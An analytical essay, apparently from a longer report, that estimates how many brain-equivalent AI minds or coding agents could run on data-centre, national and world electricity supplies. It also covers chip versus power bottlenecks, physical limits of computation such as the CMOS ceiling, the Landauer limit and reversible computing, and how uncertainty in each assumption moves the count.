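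The United States generated 4,425 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 505 gigawatts, and the US Energy Information Administration's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts 4,539 terawatt-hours for 2026. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) reports that renewable sources produced 10,730 terawatt-hours worldwide in 2025, or 33.8% of the total, which implies a total of about 31,750 terawatt-hours, an average of 3,620 gigawatts. The IEA's figure for world consumption, 28,600 terawatt-hours, is about 10% lower, mostly because power stations use some electricity themselves and grids lose some.

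The IEA now projects that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, an average of 114 gigawatts, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). It previously projected 950 terawatt-hours. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that the agency expects the world to use 33,600 terawatt-hours that year, so data centres would use around 3% of the total under either projection.

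### Totals for each supply

The table divides each supply by three values of power per mind. One is 20 watts, the power a brain uses. Another is about 6.7 kilowatts, the base brain-equivalent case, in which a mind needs 10^15 FLOP/s and runs on H100s at 30% utilisation. The last column uses 60 watts, roughly the facility power per coding agent when eight B300 chips ran DeepSeek V4 Pro in the AgentX test.

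| Supply | Average power | Brains, at 20 W | Brain-equivalent minds, at 6.7 kW | Coding agents, at 60 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest AI site, November 2026 | 0.9 GW | 45 million | 130,000 | 15 million |
| All AI chips sold through 2025 | 21 GW | 1.1 billion | 3.1 million | 350 million |
| All data centres, 2025 | 55 GW | 2.8 billion | 8.2 million | 920 million |
| All data centres, 2030 (IEA projection) | 114 GW | 5.7 billion | 17 million | 1.9 billion |
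| US electricity, 2025 | 505 GW | 25 billion | 75 million | 8.4 billion |
| World electricity, 2025 | 3,620 GW | 180 billion | 540 million | 60 billion |

The rows for the United States and the world show scale and are not forecasts. Using a whole grid's electricity to run minds would cut off every home, hospital and factory, including chip factories. Even the rows for all data centres assume that operators replace the machines that store files and host websites with AI chips, and that nobody trains new models.

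About 3.6 billion people have jobs. A mind that runs day and night works as many hours as 4.2 full-time employees. In the base case, where a mind needs 10^15 FLOP/s and runs on H100s, the power used by all of today's data centres could therefore support the equivalent of 34 million workers, or 1% of the present workforce. The world's entire electricity supply could support the equivalent of 2.3 billion. Replacing the H100s with GB200s would raise that to between 4.0 and 4.6 billion, more than the number of people who now have jobs.

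In the agent column, the 55 gigawatts that data centres already use could run 920 million agents at once. Over a week, they would work more hours than all the world's workers. But these agents run on an efficient open model, and many would do less than a person's work. Agents on the most capable models would need an estimated 0.7 to 4.2 kilowatts each, as calculated earlier, so the same power would run only 13 million to 79 million of them.

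The brain column compares only energy use. Eight billion human brains use about 160 gigawatts, nearly three times as much as all data centres.

### Power for a billion workers

We can also start from a workforce and calculate the power needed to match its hours. A billion full-time workers put in as many hours as 240 million minds running continuously, so matching their hours would take less than a quarter of the power needed to run a billion minds continuously.

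| Basis | Power per mind | A billion minds running at once | A billion full-time workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain's own power | 20 W | 20 GW | 4.8 GW |
| Coding agent in AgentX, if it equalled a worker | 60 W | 60 GW | 14 GW |
| Epoch AI's token count for OpenAI | 410 W | 410 GW | 98 GW |
| Li's token count, at 2 kW per chip | 1.1 kW | 1,100 GW | 260 GW |
| Prices paid for analysts' work | 2.5 kW | 2,500 GW | 600 GW |
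| Base brain-equivalent case | 6.7 kW | 6,700 GW | 1,600 GW |

If Epoch AI's estimate is right, a billion workers could run on the electricity that the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030. In the base case, they would need 1,600 gigawatts, or 44% of the electricity the world generates now. World consumption is growing by about 1,100 terawatt-hours a year, or 126 gigawatts, so meeting that need would take all of the growth for almost 13 years.

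The estimate from prices comes from a 2026 model built to answer this question. The model runs the calculation hundreds of times, drawing each input at random from a range of values. In the model, a billion AI workers would use about 5,000 terawatt-hours a year, or 570 gigawatts. Matching the whole human workforce would take around 20,000 terawatt-hours a year, and five times that workforce would take 100,000, about three times what the world generates.

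The answer depends mainly on the number of tokens in a day's work. The author originally estimated 140 million, which at $5 per million tokens put the cost of a day's work at $700, compared with about $17 in the revised estimate. With the other inputs unchanged, a billion workers would have needed over 200,000 terawatt-hours a year, more than six times the world's electricity supply. The revised numbers come largely from one company's use of a single model, so the estimate could easily change again.

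The model's author also considers whether AI could do half of the world's work by 2030, supposing that the world adds 1,000 terawatt-hours of generation a year for four years, all of it for AI. At 15 million tokens per working day, the work would need 11,000 terawatt-hours. That is nearly three times the 4,000 available, though the author calls it close to the target and concludes that average use must stay around 10 million tokens. Scaling down in proportion gives a limit of about 5.5 million tokens. This is about half of the model's central assumption for today's work, so on the model's own figures AI could not do half of the world's work by 2030 without large gains in efficiency.

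An earlier calculation, from January 2025, assumed that an AI able to do a person's job would run on one H100 drawing 500 watts. It supposed that by 2030 data centres would use 12% of the 4,000 terawatt-hours that the United States consumes each year, and that AI would account for 40% of their use. That leaves 192 terawatt-hours a year for AI:

192 terawatt-hours ÷ 4.38 megawatt-hours per H100 = 44 million H100s

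The author took a forecast of 96 gigawatts for the world's data centres in 2026 and again assigned 40% to AI, enough for about 76 million H100s. The author then cut this to about 40 million workers to allow for practical limits such as overheating, and compared the result with doubling the US workforce. Forty million minds running day and night would work as many hours as 168 million full-time workers, the size of the US labour force, but the 40 million is a worldwide total. The 500 watts per H100 also covers only the chip. At 2 kilowatts of facility power each, the American share, 192 terawatt-hours, would run 11 million H100s instead of 44 million.

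Li also used electricity to test how far the number of digital employees could grow. Li puts half of the world's electricity at 1,700 gigawatts, which would run 2.6 billion digital employees at 650 watts each, or about 1.5 billion at the 1.1 kilowatts in the table above.

Li's projection of 72 billion digital employees by 2035 requires much less power than these figures suggest, because Li expects models to become 52 times as efficient. Li projects that 360 million chips will be installed that year. At the 1.5 kilowatts per chip that Li uses for the half-the-world case, they would draw 540 gigawatts, or 7.5 watts per employee, which is less than half the power a human brain uses.

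### Whether chips or electricity set the limit

The supply of chips currently limits the worldwide number of minds more than the supply of electricity does. Data centres use only about 1.5% of the world's electricity. Their consumption grew by 17% in 2025, or roughly 70 terawatt-hours, while total demand grew by 849 terawatt-hours, according to Ember. Power stations could therefore supply many more data centres if companies had the chips to fill them and the grid connections to run them.

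The tightest parts of the chip supply are high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. The IEA reports that a shortage of this memory developed in the six months before its 2026 study and will probably last until at least the end of 2027. The agency's World Energy Outlook, published in November, lists packaging, memory and power equipment as the main bottlenecks and says they limit its projection of data-centre electricity use.

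Li compares the limits by supposing that humanity devotes half of each resource to digital employees. Half of 2026's packaging capacity would produce enough chips for 75 million employees. Half of the memory would be enough for 150 million, half of the most advanced processor wafers for 450 million, and half of the electricity for 2.6 billion. This exaggerates the gap between chips and electricity because it compares one year's chip production with a power supply that is available every year. If chips last five years, packaging at the 2026 rate would eventually support about 375 million employees, which is still only a seventh of the number the electricity could run.

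Electricity is already the main obstacle in some places, where companies that have bought chips may be unable to power them. Developers in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland have planned far more data-centre capacity than the local grids can support, according to Asianet Newsable. Worldwide, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting for a grid connection, Infobae reports, though these include power plants and batteries as well as large consumers.

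Some American developers are trying to avoid the wait by building their own gas-fired power stations. In August 2026 the IEA counted plans for about 180 gigawatts of gas plants linked to US data centres, according to TRT Haber. But an earlier IEA study cited satellite images showing that only about a fifth of on-site gas projects had begun clearing land or building. An on-site plant also needs 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre it serves to keep the supply reliable, and turbines are scarce. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, written in 2025, estimates that the three largest manufacturers will sell about 100 gigawatts of gas turbines in five years. At that rate, building the planned American plants alone would take all of their output for nine years. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply data centres with only 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030.

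Electricity could become the tighter limit worldwide within a few years. By the earlier estimate, the chips that Epoch AI expects manufacturers to have shipped by the end of 2027 would need roughly 120 to 140 gigawatts of facility power. Starting from the newer count of 20.2 million H100-equivalents raises this to between 160 and 180 gigawatts, of which about 30 was in use or on order by the end of 2025. The remaining 130 to 150 gigawatts is more than the 120 that the IEA expects the whole industry to add by 2030. Both figures are uncertain, and the one for chips assumes two more years of very fast growth. If they are even roughly right, many chips will lack power before the end of the decade. Li also expects packaging and memory shortages to ease between 2028 and 2031, and electricity to become a serious constraint from 2030.

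Money could speed up the supply of either chips or power. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, invested $150 billion over five years, while Nvidia was on course for about $200 billion of revenue in 2025 alone, so chip buyers could afford to pay for new factories. They could also pay more for power. Generation is only about 7% of the cost of a data centre, and paying twice as much to get turbines sooner would raise that to about 14%. Turbine makers are cautious about expanding because a new factory needs decades of demand to pay for itself, and several came close to bankruptcy after expanding too much in the early 2000s.

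Whether chips or power is scarce also determines which improvements would increase the number of minds. While chips are scarce, a chip that does the same work on half the power lowers electricity bills but adds few minds, because manufacturers can't make more chips. Once power is scarce, the same chip would let a site run twice as many minds.

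## Counts near the physical limits of computation

Physics limits how far engineers can reduce the power a chip needs for the same work. Researchers have estimated several ceilings on how many operations a machine can perform per joule. At 10^15 FLOP/s per mind, these ceilings would allow from about 100 million to hundreds of billions or more minds per gigawatt. The estimates differ mostly because they allow different kinds of machines.

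### The ceiling for conventional chips

Nearly all processors use CMOS, a technology that represents a 1 or a 0 by whether a tiny piece of circuit holds electric charge. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient such chips could become. Their model adds two costs, switching the transistors and charging the wires between them:

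energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

Nobody knows how low each term could go, so they gave every quantity a range.

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules |
| Switches per 4-bit operation, and wires charged | 30 to 3,000 |
| Capacitance of the wires, per metre | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 farads |
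| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The smallest estimate of the number of switches assumes a bare circuit of about 300 transistors that multiplies two 4-bit numbers, with a tenth of the transistors switching each time. The largest estimate allows for the control circuits that a real chip needs. Wire capacitance has hardly changed in 15 years, so its range runs from today's value down to a tenth of it.

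With the middle value of every range, the transistors and the wires each use about 5 × 10^-17 joules, which allows roughly 9 × 10^15 operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew values at random many times and got an average of 4.7 × 10^15. Their figure is lower because the larger of the two energies makes up most of the total in each draw.

These are 4-bit operations. A multiplying circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation takes 16 times the energy. That lowers the ceiling to 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule, 207 times what an H100 achieves on its rated power. If the rest of the data centre improves in step with the chips, then

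500,000 minds × 207 = about 100 million minds per gigawatt

This count assumes the chips run at peak performance, where each mind would need about 10 watts, half the power a brain uses. At 30% utilisation, the count would fall to 31 million.

The standard deviation of the estimate is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. One standard deviation either way gives 20 million to 520 million minds per gigawatt.

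The model underestimates the energy needed for memory, because it counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits. Fetching one bit from a separate memory chip now takes about 5 × 10^-12 joules, so fetching a 16-bit number would use as much energy as 23,000 operations at the ceiling. Reaching the ceiling would therefore require better memory, or programs that reuse each number tens of thousands of times. But Ho and colleagues also left out machines that compute inside their memory, use light for signals, or recover the energy in their circuits, any of which might exceed the ceiling.

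If efficiency keeps improving at the 34% a year that Pilz and colleagues measured, a 207-fold gain would take about 18 years. Recent progress in manufacturing has been slower. Lee (2026) reports in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* that in June 2026 IBM presented a chip up to 70% more energy-efficient than the one it announced in 2021. IBM expects the technology to reach the market within about five years. Multiplying efficiency by 200 would take ten successive gains of 70%, although AI chips also improve through better design.

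### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information always produces some heat. Consider a memory cell that is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1. A system with two equally likely states has an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Resetting the cell to 0, whatever it held before, leaves only one possible state, which has no entropy. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. At temperature T they do so by absorbing T times that amount of heat. At 300 kelvin, or about 27°C:

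kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit

Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10^-21 joules, which is kT without the factor of ln 2. The slip doesn't affect their ceiling, because they took the energy per switch from other studies.

One FLOP erases many bits in an ordinary chip because, as *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) explains, each logic gate can discard up to one bit. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs, and once the chip overwrites the inputs, nothing records which pair it was.

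The 4-bit multiplier that Ho and colleagues describe has 16 AND gates and 12 adders. Each adder consists of two to five gates, so there are about 64 gates in all. A 16-bit version would need about 16 times as many, or roughly 1,000. At one bit per gate, that makes 1,000 erasures per FLOP:

10^15 FLOP/s × 1,000 × 2.9 × 10^-21 joules = 0.0029 watts per mind

10^9 watts ÷ 0.0029 watts = about 350 billion minds per gigawatt

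A real chip has far more circuitry than a bare multiplier. An H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle. If each FLOP required 100,000 bit erasures, a mind would need 0.29 watts, and a gigawatt could run 3.5 billion minds.

A machine might also erase far fewer bits. DaemonicSigil points out in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that multiplying two 8-bit numbers need not erase more than the 16 bits of input. At 16 erasures per operation, a gigawatt could run about 22 trillion minds. But the machine would have to avoid erasing anything at the gates between input and output, which ordinary logic can't do.

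Even at 1,000 erasures per FLOP, the Landauer limit allows about 1,200 times as many operations per joule as the ceiling for CMOS chips. Part of this gap exists because random thermal motion can flip a bit that holds too little energy. Ho and colleagues estimate that a dependable switch needs 10 to 100 times the minimum energy. Charging the wires and running control circuits account for the rest of the gap. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* projected that processors would reach the Landauer limit 15 to 60 years after 2016, but if Ho and colleagues are right, conventional chips will stop well short of it.

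The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, but cooling a computer doesn't get around it, because refrigeration also takes energy. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, describes a superconducting memory bit that flips at −269°C using an estimated five times the limit for that temperature. That is about 2 × 10^-22 joules, less than a tenth of the limit at room temperature. But a refrigerator has to move the heat from 4.2 kelvin to a room at 300 kelvin, and even a perfect one raises the total energy 71-fold, to 1.4 × 10^-20 joules, which is five times the limit at room temperature. Real refrigerators need more. Cooling can make efficient devices possible, but it can't bring the total energy below the room-temperature limit.

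### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit applies only when a machine erases information. A computer that never erased anything could in theory use as little energy per operation as its designers wanted. But a long calculation fills the memory with intermediate results, and clearing them counts as erasure.

Charles Bennett, another IBM physicist, found a way around this in 1973. The machine first runs the calculation forwards, keeping a record of every step. It then copies the answer into blank memory. Finally it runs the calculation backwards until the rest of the memory is back in its original state, which Works in Progress compares to a hiker retracing their steps. An ordinary computer that adds 3 and 5 keeps only the 8, while a reversible one might also keep the 3, from which it can recover the 5.

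The method roughly doubles the number of steps and needs enough memory to hold the record. A mind that ran for years would still have to erase some things, or its memory would keep growing. But the minimum power needed to erase a billion bits a second is only 3 × 10^-12 watts, and at that power per mind, a gigawatt could run 3.5 × 10^20 minds. The Landauer limit therefore gives no useful upper bound on the number of minds that reversible machines could run.

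In practice, the energy used per operation depends mostly on speed. An ordinary chip changes the voltage on its wires abruptly and turns all the stored energy into heat. A reversible chip changes the voltage gradually and recovers part of the energy. Slower changes produce less heat per operation. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the London company Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy use to a quarter. Two chips running at half speed then do the work of one at full speed with half the power.

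Slowing chips further would require an enormous number of them. If the same rule held for a chip running 100 times slower, a gigawatt could run 100 times as many minds, but each mind would need 100 times as many chips, so the site would need 10,000 times as many. Starting from 500,000 H100s, that is 5 billion chips, about 250 times the number of H100-equivalents sold through 2025. The minds need not be slow, because an H100 at a hundredth of its normal speed would still run about 18 million clock cycles a second, while neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second.

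Leakage sets another limit, since transistors lose a little current however slowly they switch. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion transistors of an older design would leak 520 watts, while the same number of low-leakage transistors would leak about 0.01 watts. A reversible H100 slowed 100-fold would use about 0.07 watts for switching, so even with low-leakage transistors, slowing it much further would gain little.

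Hardware is still far from these speeds and savings. Vaire tested its first chip, Ice River, in August 2025. The chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Three months earlier, Kahn (2025), in *Startup working on 'reversible computing' chip for AI*, had reported savings of 50% in initial tests. Frank (2021), in *Reversible Computing*, called the approach "the only future for general digital computing", and he now works for Vaire.

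Frank says Ice River is the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that recovers energy. Its logic is deliberately simple. Earley told eeNews Europe that it consists of adders and shift registers, which move bits along a row. The chip uses a 22-nanometre manufacturing process, several generations older than those used for AI chips. Vaire designed a second chip to compete on performance as well as energy, but Peddie, in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, describes the company's early chips as proofs of concept.

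A 30% energy saving would allow 43% more minds per gigawatt, about as much as AI chips gain in a year of ordinary progress. Ice River is important because it recovers energy at all, and later designs can in principle recover much more. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, told Science News that the technology would take a long time to become mainstream, partly because it is slow.

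### Whether the brain is already near the practical limit

Jacob Cannell, who writes on the online forum LessWrong, has argued that a conventional computer can't be much more energy-efficient than the brain at doing what the brain does. If he is right, the power needed per mind will level off near 20 watts, or about 50 million minds per gigawatt. His argument does not cover reversible computers, which he doubts will be practical in the foreseeable future.

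Cannell starts with the chance that heat flips a bit, which falls exponentially with the energy that holds the bit in place. At 0.1 electronvolts (1.6 × 10^-20 joules) the chance is a percent or two, and at 1 electronvolt it is about 2 in 10^17. He therefore estimates that a reliable bit requires an energy of up to about 50 times kT ln 2.

He then applies this to the brain's wiring. He treats a wire as a chain of sections one nanometre long, each of which must pay for the bit again, so a bit costs about 10^-19 joules per nanometre. The brain has about a billion metres of fibres, or 10^18 nanometres, each carrying perhaps 10 bits a second:

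10^18 nanometres × 10 bits per second × 10^-19 joules = 1 watt

Synapses, he argues, multiply signals by a stored strength, and they do it with quantities of charge instead of digits. Doubling the precision of such a device takes four times as many charged particles, because random variation averages out slowly. A precision of 8 bits takes about 65,000 particles. At 0.1 electronvolts each, one multiplication costs about 10^-15 joules:

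10^14 to 10^15 multiplications per second × 10^-15 joules = 0.1 to 1 watt

The two minimums total 1 to 2 watts, and Cannell puts the brain's actual use at about 10, so he concludes that little room for improvement remains. He also thinks efficient machines will have to resemble brains by storing each connection strength where they use it. Moving 10^15 bits of connection strengths three centimetres across a circuit board would take 3,000 joules by his figures. A machine that did this 100 times a second for a single mind would draw 300 kilowatts.

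Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had claimed that the brain is about six orders of magnitude short of the thermodynamic limit. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because they are based on different minimums. At 20 watts and 10^15 operations a second, the brain uses 2 × 10^-14 joules per operation, about 7 million times kT ln 2. Cannell's minimum for the same operation is hundreds of thousands of times kT ln 2, because he assumes a particular kind of device.

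In April 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered a $250 prize for checking Cannell's argument. DaemonicSigil disputed how much energy reliability requires. A reliable bit needs a large amount of stored energy, but a machine can recover most of it when erasing the bit, and the minimum loss physics allows is only kT ln 2. Cannell replied that conventional chips and brains lose all of the stored energy. Both are correct, since DaemonicSigil was discussing what physics allows and Cannell what present technology does. Cannell's figure of 1.6 × 10^-19 joules for a reliable bit falls well within the range that Ho and colleagues use for a transistor switch.

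DaemonicSigil's objection to the synapse calculation is similar. A machine doesn't have to multiply with quantities of charge, and the thermodynamic minimum for a digital 8-bit multiplication is about 20,000 times lower than Cannell's figure. But conventional digital chips would use far more energy than that minimum. The efficiency limit that Ho and colleagues calculated for them, converted to 8 bits, is about 8.5 × 10^-16 joules per operation, nearly the same as Cannell's 10^-15. Two quite different models therefore suggest that conventional hardware needs roughly a watt for 10^15 low-precision operations a second, before counting memory and cooling.

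Cannell's position on wires held up less well. Steven Byrnes, a physicist, argued in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* that there is no minimum energy needed to move a bit. For example, all the data stored on Earth travels around the Sun every year using practically no energy. Chips use so much energy in their wires because transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, and designers use the same voltage for the wires. A signal of about 0.7 millivolts would stand out from the noise in a wire. Energy rises with the square of the voltage, so wires now use around 500,000 times more energy than they need, which Byrnes rounds to six orders of magnitude.

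To use this, engineers would need either a switch that works at about a millivolt or billions of tiny voltage converters on every chip. Byrnes lists several candidates, including microscopic mechanical relays. He thinks they could work in principle but doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon.

Another participant, spxtr, checked Cannell's lower bound of about 10^-14 joules per bit per millimetre against an ordinary coaxial cable. If 1 watt of signal enters 100 metres of the cable, 0.906 watts turn into heat. The cable could carry at most 160 billion bits a second, so the loss is about 6 × 10^-17 joules per bit per millimetre, less than 1/150 of Cannell's bound.

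Cannell replied that he regretted calling his limit "fundamental" and had meant a trade-off between energy and space, since a coaxial cable is vastly thicker than a wire on a chip. He still thought it significant that brains and chips, which developed separately, use similar amounts of energy to send a bit a given distance. Byrnes considered this a coincidence. The contest's organiser, a self-described layman in these subjects, writes in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* that he was initially very sympathetic to Cannell's view but became much more sceptical. He now considers the model of wires as nanometre-long sections "likely invalid".

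Some physicists also doubt that neurons are efficient. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert notes that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its output fibre, and he expects it to be very far from the theoretical limits. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes anywhere near the Landauer limit. These opinions count against the claim that the brain is close to the thermodynamic limit, but not against Cannell's narrower claim about conventional machines.

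The most important objection for the number of minds is that the brain's algorithm may use more operations than a mind needs. Even if every synapse worked as efficiently as possible, a mind might not need 10^15 synaptic operations a second. A comment on the award post points out that a person may take several minutes to multiply two numbers, a rate of less than 0.01 FLOP/s. Synaptic operations are internal steps, like the switching of a V100's transistors, so counting them doesn't measure output as a chip's FLOP/s does.

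Cannell offers evidence that the brain's methods are good. People recognise objects in a fraction of a second, which leaves time for only a few dozen steps from neuron to neuron, and artificial networks trained on images develop features like those in the visual cortex. But this evidence comes mostly from vision, which evolution had hundreds of millions of years to improve. It also shows only that these methods are efficient under the brain's constraints. A method that needs a million steps in a row would take neurons too long but may suit a chip, which can perform that many in about a millisecond.

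Cannell's argument is therefore a reasonable guide to conventional hardware running a program much like the brain's. Even then, 50 million minds per gigawatt is cautious, because his minimums of 1 to 2 watts per mind would allow 500 million to a billion. Exceeding that range would require a different kind of hardware or a program that needs fewer operations than the brain.

### Sunlight and the Sun's whole output

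The largest counts in the literature apply these efficiencies to the Sun's energy. About 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the Earth, 48,000 times the world's average electricity generation. The Sun's total output is about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. Collecting all of it would require a shell or swarm of structures around the Sun, known as a Dyson sphere.

| Basis | Power per mind | Minds per gigawatt | Sunlight reaching Earth | Sun's whole output |
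|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100s at peak | 2 kW | 500,000 | 9 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^23 |
| Brain's own power | 20 W | 50 million | 9 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^25 |
| CMOS ceiling, 16-bit | 10 W | 100 million | 2 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^25 |
| Landauer limit, 100,000 erasures per FLOP | 0.29 W | 3.5 billion | 6 × 10^17 | 1 × 10^27 |
| Landauer limit, 1,000 erasures per FLOP | 2.9 mW | 350 billion | 6 × 10^19 | 1 × 10^29 |

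Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) uses estimates of 10^42 operations a second for a planet-sized computer powered by a star and 10^17 for a human brain, which gives 10^25 minds. If the computer uses the Sun's whole output, each mind gets 38 watts, about twice the power of a brain, and the computer performs 2.6 × 10^15 operations per joule. That efficiency is roughly half the ceiling that Ho and colleagues later calculated for 4-bit arithmetic.

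In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom estimates that a Dyson sphere could power about 10^47 operations a second, assuming its computers work close to the Landauer limit. At 10^17 operations a second per brain, that would be enough for 10^30 minds. But the estimate allows only about one bit erasure per operation. If each operation is a FLOP in ordinary logic that erases 1,000 bits, the total falls to about 10^27 minds.

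These totals depend on the computation assumed for a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for brain emulation include 10^18 FLOP/s for simulating spiking neurons and 10^25 if metabolism is included. At 10^42 operations a second, the first estimate would allow 10^24 minds and the second 10^17.

The totals also assume that nearly all the sunlight becomes useful electricity. The Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight it receives, and ordinary solar panels convert only about a fifth of the light that hits them into electricity. Using all the sunlight would also mean covering the oceans and farmland with panels.

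A computer around the Sun would also have to get rid of its heat. A shell at the Earth's distance that radiated the Sun's whole output from its outer surface would reach about 120°C. To stay at the 27°C assumed for the Landauer limit, the shell would have to be 1.7 times as far from the Sun, with three times the area. Running at 120°C would raise the minimum energy needed for each erasure by only about 30%, but most chips today can't run that hot.

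The largest totals would also require a vast amount of memory. If each of 10^29 minds needed its own 600 terabytes, the upper estimate for the brain's synapses, the total would be about 5 × 10^44 bits. Suppose, for illustration, that each bit took a thousand silicon atoms, which is far denser than today's memory chips. The storage would still weigh about a third as much as the Moon.

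## How far each assumption moves the count

The number of minds depends most on how much computation each one needs, both on current chips and near the physical limits. The table gives the count for a gigawatt of H100s if each mind needs the bottom, middle or top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, or 10^21 FLOP/s, which he thinks is very probably enough.

| FLOP/s per mind | Peak, 1.4 kW per chip | Peak, 2 kW per chip | 30% utilisation, 2 kW | 5% utilisation, 2 kW |
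|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 70 million | 50 million | 15 million | 2.5 million |
| 10^15 | 700,000 | 500,000 | 150,000 | 25,000 |
| 10^17 | 7,000 | 5,000 | 1,500 | 250 |
| 10^21 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.025 |

The hardware assumptions change the count by a factor of 28 across each row, while the brain estimate changes it by a factor of 100 million down each column. If a mind requires 10^21 FLOP/s, running one would take 2 gigawatts with the hardware at peak throughput, or almost 7 gigawatts at 30% utilisation.

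### Combining the uncertainties

Suppose that brain-equivalent compute lies between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s and utilisation between 5% and 30%. Precision adds a factor of 4, roughly the difference in speed between 16-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, and facility power adds a factor of 1.5. Taking every input at its worst and then at its best gives counts that differ by

10,000 × 6 × 4 × 1.5 = 360,000

Multiplying the ranges together overstates the uncertainty, because the errors are unlikely to all point the same way. A better method is to add the variances of the inputs' logarithms, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. This works for independent inputs because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and the variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances. Two independent inputs that each span a factor of 10 therefore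 give a range of 10^√2, about 26, instead of 100.

The example assumes that each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and that the logarithm of each input follows a bell curve. The variance of that logarithm is then proportional to the square of the range's width in orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also assumes a bell curve for the logarithm of chip shipments when it estimates how much memory the world's AI chips contain.

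| Input | Assumed 90% range | Width, orders of magnitude | Width squared | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-equivalent compute | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s | 4.00 | 16.00 | 94% |
| Utilisation | 5% to 30% | 0.78 | 0.61 | 4% |
| Precision | 16-bit to 4-bit | 0.60 | 0.36 | 2% |
| Facility power per chip | 1.4 to 2.1 kW | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.2% |
| Total | | 4.12 | 17.00 | 100% |

With the middle value of every range, a gigawatt runs about 140,000 minds. The 90% interval is roughly 1,200 to 16 million, a total width of 4.12 orders of magnitude (the square root of 17), or a factor of about 13,000. The top of the precision range applies only to chips newer than the H100, which has no 4-bit arithmetic.

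Perfect measurements of utilisation, precision and facility power would narrow the interval only from a factor of 13,000 to a factor of 10,000. Settling the estimate of the brain's computation instead would narrow it to a factor of 10.

These ranges are assumptions. Carlsmith calls 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible for the brain but doesn't present it as a 90% interval, and his probabilities leave room for much higher figures. Epoch AI based its utilisation range partly on its own estimates for two models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1. Someone more confident about the brain might choose 10^14 to 10^16, in which case brain-equivalent compute would account for 80% of the variance and the whole interval would span a factor of about 170. The other three inputs together would matter as much as the brain range only if that range narrowed to a factor of ten.

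The calculation also assumes that arithmetic, rather than memory, limits the count. If every mind needs its own synaptic weights, a gigawatt of H100s has memory for only 67 to 13,000 minds. Lowering the estimate of the brain's computation from 10^15 to 10^13 FLOP/s would then add no minds, because memory would already be full. A brain with more synapses needs more memory and probably more arithmetic, so the two requirements aren't independent.

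### The same calculation for work

Work-equivalent counts replace the brain's FLOP/s with the computation needed to match an hour of human work, which is the number of tokens needed multiplied by the computation per token. The token range below runs from human thinking speed to GPT-5's heaviest use on METR's tasks. The quality range runs from 15.8%, the share of freelance projects on which Fable 5 matched or beat a professional, to 100%, for an agent whose work is always good enough.

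| Input | Assumed 90% range | Width, orders of magnitude | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per hour of human work | 30,000 to 1 million | 1.52 | 54% |
| Share of work good enough to use | 16% to 100% | 0.80 | 15% |
| Computation per token | 100 to 600 billion FLOP | 0.78 | 14% |
| Utilisation | 5% to 30% | 0.78 | 14% |
| Precision | 8-bit to 4-bit | 0.30 | 2% |
| Facility power per chip | 1.4 to 2.1 kW | 0.18 | 1% |
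| Total | | 2.07 | 100% |

Tokens, quality and model size (which determines the computation per token) account for 83% of the variance. The interval spans a factor of about 120, less than a hundredth of the factor for brains. It may be too narrow, since Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI, 400,000 to around 300 million workers, spans a factor of 750 even though it doesn't allow for the quality of the work.

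The range for computation per token covers only what outsiders don't know about GPT-5, and the choice of model can matter more. Li and Bye estimate that the same chips could run 11 to 58 times as many agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro as on the most capable models. Using a factor of 25 for model size would raise its share of the variance to 35% and lower the share for tokens to 41%.

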